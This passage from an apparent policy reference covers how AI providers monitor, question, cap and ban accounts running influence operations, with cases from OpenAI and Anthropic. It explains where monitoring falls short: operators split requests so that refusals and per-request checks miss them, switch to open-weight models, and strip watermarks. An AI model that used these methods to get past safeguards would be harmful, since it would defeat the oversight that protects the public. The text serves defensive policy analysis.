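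Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on those alone. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited at the time. So even this narrower search mainly found people campaigning openly.

Clio's safety runs cover only consumer chats and part of the API traffic. They exclude some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from retaining their data.

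Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, which works from summaries of single exchanges, examines fewer people more closely. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) explains that each summary is only a few hundred tokens long, so hundreds fit into a single request. The model then writes a report that rates the potential harm and cites specific exchanges, so that a reviewer can check its conclusions. When staff compared summaries with the originals, they judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether there was harm.

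The overall report usually covers one user, so each of the four Alder Bay accounts would normally get a separate report based on its six comments. A provider could instead have the model write one report from the summaries of a group of linked accounts. Sumers and colleagues do not describe a test of this, but a combined report could show that A's nurse and C's baker were making the same argument about the same tram.

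The approach may work less well when an AI agent does the posting. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that agents operating a computer were much harder to monitor than chatbots, even with hierarchical summarisation.

### What one provider cannot see

Linking accounts within one company doesn't reveal the part of an operation that runs on other companies' models. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write prompts for images that Claude could not produce, so another company's model probably made the pictures. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator only after a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban. Two of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report began with outside tips.

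When an operator runs open-weight models, the provider has even less evidence to find. The fullest example is OpenAI's description of the Chinese "cyber special operations". In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned one ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 that person had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister.

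The plan had six parts. Fake accounts would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, and email accounts posing as foreign residents would send Japanese politicians complaints about her immigration policy. Three other parts dealt with the cost of living, accusations of far-right sympathies and anger at American tariffs. The last called for positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

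ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead. At the end of the month, the user wanted a status report polished. The report kept five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia. It said the operators had launched hashtags and asked Japanese influencers for support, and that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The memes OpenAI found under one of the hashtags did not appear to come from its models.

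Other reports that the user brought for editing described a much larger effort. They mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams in other provinces and more than 100 tactics. Some of these tactics went well beyond comments. The user described:

- spreading a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to suggest that the dissident Jie Lijian had died;
- provoking another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about the replies;
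- posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal.

OpenAI could not confirm every claim, but some matched public evidence. Voice of America had reported the false news of Jie's death in 2023, and X had restricted Hui's account. OpenAI also linked parts of the effort through a single X account, which had posted the hashtag against Takaichi in November 2025 and insulted a Chinese dissident and a human rights group the previous January. Model providers usually cannot see this kind of link, though social platforms and outside researchers can.

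According to one update, over 50,000 posts had appeared on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of the posts, or about 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. The harassment may have been more effective, since some dissidents posted less or gave up entirely, according to the reports.

OpenAI could not have found this operation by counting messages or accounts, because it saw only one user editing documents, with no batches of comments and no group of accounts to link. The user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not verify this, though it had already caught users from China in 2025 who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails. The Russian operation Storm-1516 is further evidence that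 operators run models themselves, since Icard and colleagues traced its articles mainly to Llama 3 models.

None of these cases shows that limits or bans drove the operators to open-weight models. They may have preferred to keep secret work off an American company's servers, although one user did upload status reports to them. But rewording a short comment does not require a leading model (Dash and colleagues used GPT-3.5), so a well-resourced operator would lose little if commercial providers limited paraphrases. The limit would mostly affect smaller operators who depend on commercial accounts, like the one in Bangladesh. It would not have affected the campaign against Takaichi, which OpenAI discovered because a user asked for help with the paperwork.

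## What a provider should do with a flagged account

After a reviewer has examined a flagged account, the provider's options range from leaving it alone to telling the police. A severe response needs more evidence than a mild one. The choice also depends on the terms the customer agreed to, which differ between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### What the rules forbid

All three companies forbid deception, but they have different rules on honest political messages sent in bulk. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban political campaigning, lobbying and election interference as well as deceit, spam and impersonation. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers all users and applies even if a person reviews every message.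 Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT for internal memos, and for speeches and slogans that a person will deliver.

Anthropic has moved the other way. Its June 2024 policy forbade promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. The company later narrowed that ban because it had limited policy research, civic education and political writing, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). The current *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026. It also drops an earlier ban on personalised campaign targeting, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. A new section forbids fake personas that mislead people about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it. The section brings together existing rules that were scattered and covers commercial as well as political deception, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy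 update* (2026).

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. It doesn't mention campaigning, and it allows exceptions, for example for educational or artistic work.

| Does the provider forbid this? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments by invented residents | Yes, as astroturfing | Yes, as fake personas | Probably, under a general ban on deceptive actions |
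| Posing as a real person | Yes | Yes, except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction | Yes, if the aim is to deceive |
| Hiding who paid for a message | Only under its general ban on deceit | Yes, if the message is meant to influence opinion or officials | Only under its general ban on deceptive actions |
| A candidate's own texts to voters, in many versions | Yes | No, unless automated messages at scale hide that AI produced them | No |

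So the candidate's staff who wanted forty versions of a reminder to vote would probably break OpenAI's rules but not the other providers'. The tenants' group is a harder case. If its secretary drafts thirty members' letters to the town council, OpenAI might call that lobbying, but OpenAI's help page doesn't define the word.

None of these policies sets a maximum number of variants per customer. Anthropic forbids using several accounts to send "identical or similar inputs", but only if the inputs break another rule. A high multiplicity score is therefore never a violation in itself, and the reviewer has to find deception or, at OpenAI, campaigning at scale.

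### Watching, then asking

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Patterns take time to appear, so a provider should usually respond to a high score by monitoring the account. It marks the account, keeps its logs, and has a reviewer look again after, say, 30 days. A high score justifies this without other evidence. Monitoring also doesn't alert the operator, which gives investigators time to find linked accounts before anyone abandons them.

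Watching a flagged account intrudes on the customer's privacy, and customers can't object because they don't know about it. Watching should therefore end on a fixed date, when the reviewer either acts or closes the file. It also fails when the harm comes quickly. The Alder Bay employee could collect ten comments and post them under the newspaper's story within an hour.

Asking the customer makes sense once a reviewer has seen something that bulk doesn't explain, such as ten invented speakers. Four questions cover most cases:

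- Who will appear to have written the messages?
- Have those people agreed?
- Where will the messages appear?
- Who is paying for them?

The tenants' secretary could answer the provider in two minutes. Someone who reads little English, or who ignores email from software companies, may not answer at all, so silence shouldn't count as guilt. Operators can lie, but a reviewer can check their answers against what they do on the account. If a customer says the comments are for a novel, then pastes in a link to that morning's news, the reviewer has reason to doubt the answer.

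The model can also ask about a request when it receives it, without accusing the user. If a user wants comments written as ten angry residents, for example, the model can ask who will post them. It can offer to draft one comment in the company's own name, or a template that real residents can rewrite.

### When OpenAI asked everyone

After opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, OpenAI initially required every developer to describe what they planned to build and wait for approval. It also set token quotas and rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, a stricter rule on short social posts than any of the three companies has now.

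OpenAI then stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them for purposes it hadn't expected to be so common. Influence operations had featured prominently in its early risk assessments, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

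OpenAI had also capped the length of generated texts, because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long articles. After a pilot study of longer texts, it concluded that the cap had little effect on violations. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

OpenAI's account of the pilot is among the few pieces of public evidence on whether caps work, but it is limited evidence because it gives no figures and concerns a cap on length, not on the number of variants. It does show how easily a company can design a limit for the misuse it expects and then encounter a different kind.

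Application review also depended on having few customers. At five minutes each, checking the stated purposes of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would take about 57,000 people a year. OpenAI still requires a smaller group, services that resell direct access to its models, to get approval first. That could help with resellers who mix many clients' traffic, although fraudulent resellers won't apply.

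### Checking identity

A provider should ask for proof of identity when it doubts who holds an account, for example because several accounts look linked or a banned user seems to have returned. A batch of paraphrases doesn't call the holder's identity into question. The Alder Bay employee could show a driving licence, and the French agency that filled about 70 invented news sites could presumably have shown its company papers.

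Identity checks are hardest on people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, and on people without the right documents. Operators can borrow or buy someone else's documents, though that adds to their costs.

A provider could also offer verification to agencies and campaigns that need hundreds of variants of a message. They would name themselves and state who signs the messages, so reviewers would have less reason to interrupt them. Anthropic runs similar programmes, through which security and life-science customers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

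### Limiting one account

Slowing an account down does little to hinder a comment operation, because an operator who waits an hour for ten comments can still post all day. A daily cap on finished messages, shared by all the linked accounts, is more likely to hinder it. Anthropic's policy lists both throttling and limiting among its possible responses. Rijo reports that "limit" and "warn" are new in the 2026 text.

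A cap on one account is a reasonable temporary measure when a reviewer has found signs of deception but hasn't confirmed them. The cap should lapse after a few days unless someone renews it. If the reviewer is wrong, an agency may miss a deadline, but it keeps its account and its other work. The cap won't stop batches as small as the seven Fish Food tweets.

### Refusing the request

The model can decide whether to refuse based on the request alone, without judging the account. If a user asks for ten comments by invented residents and says that ten fake accounts will post them, the model has enough evidence to refuse. Without that statement, it should ask what the comments are for, because a novelist or a teacher might want the same text.

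In 2026 Anthropic tested its models on 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The models did worse on simulated influence operations, responding appropriately to 90% and 94% of them. Anthropic wrote the tests, and real operators will try things it didn't think of.

Operators can also break a request into harmless pieces. OpenAI describes Russian-speaking malware developers who got around ChatGPT's refusals by asking for separate pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere. Comments are easier to break up than malware. If a program asks for one tenant's complaint at a time, no single request gives the model a reason to refuse, so only a check across requests can catch it. Providers should also send an account to a reviewer after a run of refusals, since a refused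 request still shows what the user wanted.

### Banning the account

A provider should ban an account only on firm evidence of more than one kind, such as deceptive requests together with matching posts under false names. Based on the earlier break-even figures, the reviewer should be about 95% sure. Anthropic's policy doesn't require that much certainty. Since November the company may act if it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 version required it to learn of one. The same wording covers everything from a warning to termination. Suspicion is a fair reason for a warning, but a provider with such a clause should require its staff to have stronger evidence before they close an account.

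Google describes a slower process. According to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation, and repeated violations may lead to more serious consequences.

Banned users may lose their past conversations, and a banned company may lose a product that runs on the model. Before banning an account, staff should save the evidence and finish looking for linked accounts, because a ban alerts the operator, who can then start again more carefully.

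Many operators start again after a ban. The Iranian operation STORM-2035 came back, and so did Stop News, which probably originated in Russia. After its return, Stop News used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models. OpenAI reports that the people behind A2Z, the comment network it banned in 2024, were linked to an operation that Anthropic later exposed, apparently the business with more than 100 political personas. A banned operator still loses time and working accounts, but the provider should expect the same people to return and should keep a record of their habits.

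### Telling platforms and authorities

A provider can send a social platform the public posts that match its logs, the names of the accounts that posted them and any web addresses involved. Sharing this information requires less evidence than a ban because it doesn't reveal anyone's conversations and the platform can check the accounts against its own data. OpenAI shares indicators from its investigations with partners, and Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate".

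Sharing tips about flagged accounts with other companies also spreads mistakes. If three companies act on one wrong tip, an innocent person loses three accounts, and each company may believe that another checked the tip. The sender should state how confident it is and why, and the recipient should investigate before acting.

A provider should generally report a flagged account to the police only if it sees a likely crime or a danger to someone, because lying about who is speaking is often legal. It also has to consider which police force to tell. The user behind the "cyber special operations" was associated with Chinese law enforcement, so a report to the local force might have reached the user's colleagues.

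According to Anthropic, a US agency can ask the company to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but the request alone doesn't require it to disclose anything.

### A cap for everyone?

A general cap on message variants would apply to customers whom nobody suspects. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, by Goldstein and colleagues, offers four criteria for judging such measures:

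- **Technical feasibility:** can someone build it?
- **Social feasibility:** do laws, institutions and incentives allow it, and can one company do it alone?
- **Downside risk:** what harm might it do?
- **Impact:** how much would it reduce the threat?

Goldstein and colleagues give criteria for assessing measures but don't sort the measures into good and bad. The next table applies those criteria to three responses, and the judgements are this reference's own.

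| | Reviewing flagged accounts | A cap on variants for all customers | A ban after investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Good, but weaker when operators split their work | Doubtful, because software has to recognise variants reliably | Good |
| Social feasibility | One provider can do it alone | Poor, because customers can move to a provider without a cap | One provider can do it alone |
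| Downside risk | Some loss of privacy | Lost work for many legitimate customers | Severe harm to a few people |
| Impact | Moderate, since comments can lead to larger plans | Small, except on operators who depend on one provider | Moderate, and often temporary |

Goldstein and colleagues mention limiting each user's output as one option. They expect such limits to reduce the scale of operations but perhaps not to stop tailored work, such as writing a few news articles. They also cite an analysis in which Micah Musser argues that restricting the best models still raises propagandists' costs, even when good free models exist.

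OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messages is the current rule closest to a general limit. The company's reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. A flat limit on volume has an advantage over investigation because it applies equally to everyone and nobody has to read a customer's messages. A cap on variants gives customers less privacy, since software must compare their texts.

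The main argument against caps is that they restrict political speech. Anthropic's retreat from its broad 2024 ban is the clearest case of a provider deciding that its own rules did so. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues. About 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules, or nearly 2,900 political conversations for each violation. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the political share at about 10% on Election Day.

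Those figures support the critics less than they seem to. Most people who asked about the election wanted information, and a cap on variants wouldn't affect them. The 0.002% is about five conversations in the sample, and it excludes any operations that Anthropic's analysis missed.

A cap would affect people who write for others, especially small groups. A national party can pay a copywriter for versions 11 to 40 of a message, but a tenants' group can't. Oakland Privacy made a related point about California's bill, arguing that bulk emails from advocates can be legitimate. If the provider exempted registered groups, as a supporter of caps might propose, those groups would have to identify themselves to a technology company before they could campaign as easily as everyone else, and the company would decide who qualifies.

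A supporter of caps can propose a higher one for commercial customers. The bicycle shop needs up to 45 headlines for one service, so a cap of 100 would allow its requests, but it would also allow every batch whose size the takedown reports give.

Operators can also switch to another provider, since some already use several AI models. Goldstein and colleagues call restrictions on access a collective action problem, because each provider gains customers by being less strict than the others. Musser's reply depends on the restricted models being better, but the difference in quality hardly matters for short comments.

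A cap low enough to hinder comment operations therefore does too much harm to other customers. A ceiling in the thousands of messages a day is easier to justify. It would slow the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, which could test thousands of versions, and few people typing into a chat window would reach it. Businesses that need more could ask for a higher limit. Providers have ordinary reasons for such limits too. OpenAI noted in 2022 that its rate limits helped customers control their spending.

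### Reading and linking customers' messages

Any response to a particular account requires software or staff to read what customers write. The provider should record who opened each file and why, and delete its copies when the reviewer closes the case.

Political messages need more care than advertisements. EU data protection law gives special protection to information that reveals political opinions, and a list of accounts flagged for comments on Israel can reveal their owners' opinions. Linking the accounts adds information about who campaigns together. The provider should keep these lists away from its sales and advertising staff, and it shouldn't give them to a government without a binding legal order.

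Some business customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't keep their messages, so reviewers have nothing to read. If the contract allows it, the provider could still calculate a multiplicity score as the text passes through and store only the score. Storing embeddings instead would not be safe, because someone can often reconstruct a short text from its embedding.

A provider that can see an account's request volume but not the text can't justify a ban, but it has grounds to question the customer. The contract can require the customer to check its own users and answer the provider's questions by a deadline. This works only if the operator is one of the customer's users, not the customer itself.

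Customers who reach a model through another company's cloud service raise a similar problem, because the cloud company holds part of the evidence. In an earlier election programme, Anthropic worked with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud to detect misuse by such customers.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. It defines this broadly as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. It leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the companies and sets no limit on message variants. Ten comments about a tram are far below the scale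 it is meant for.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated text so that software can recognise it. Organisations that publish such text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for both requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marking, so providers of older systems need to check the amended text for their deadline.

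Neither duty will do much against covert operators. They will ignore the disclosure rule, and a short comment usually has too few words to carry a reliable hidden mark. An operator can also rewrite the comment or use a model that adds no mark.

US federal law appears to impose no general duty on model providers to look for influence operations or limit paraphrases. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for foreign principals to register and label their material, but that duty falls on whoever runs the operation. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, not text. The state's new ban on AI impersonation in messages to agencies applies to whoever knowingly impersonates someone. The First Amendment restricts governments rather than companies, so a provider may refuse to write campaign messages, but a law that forced it to refuse would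 probably face a constitutional challenge.

### Appeals and publication

Customers can't contest an unexplained decision, but a full explanation shows people running an influence operation what to change to avoid detection. The provider can name the rule, the dates and the kind of text, for example "comments written as residents of Alder Bay, first week of May", and leave out how it found the text. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. If a ban would stop a company's product from working, the provider should hear the appeal before imposing the ban, unless waiting would cause serious harm.

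OpenAI promises to correct its mistakes when users appeal. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they close an account for breaking their terms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the company's services that are subject to the law.

Appeal figures are more useful when tracked over time than as a single number. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and almost eight times as many in the first half of 2026. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. The bans may have become less accurate or the reviewers more lenient, and outsiders can't tell which from combined totals.

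Providers should publish separate figures for influence operations: how many accounts they watched, questioned, limited and banned, and how many of those decisions they reversed. They should also report how investigations began, in totals that don't identify a case. People running an influence operation would learn very little from a total such as "six from outside tips and nine from automated checks". Readers also need to know what share of planted test accounts a provider detected in order to interpret a finding such as Anthropic's that misuse remained rare during the midterms.

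Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company regularly published sets of posts from state-linked accounts, and Meta has given outside researchers content from networks it removed. A model provider could give researchers the size of each batch and the generated messages it has matched to public posts, since those messages are already public.

Providers should keep exact cut-offs private, because operators who knew them would stay just under the limit, but the rules should be clearer. OpenAI forbids campaign messages "at scale" without giving a number, so a volunteer with twelve versions of a leaflet has to guess whether that is too many.
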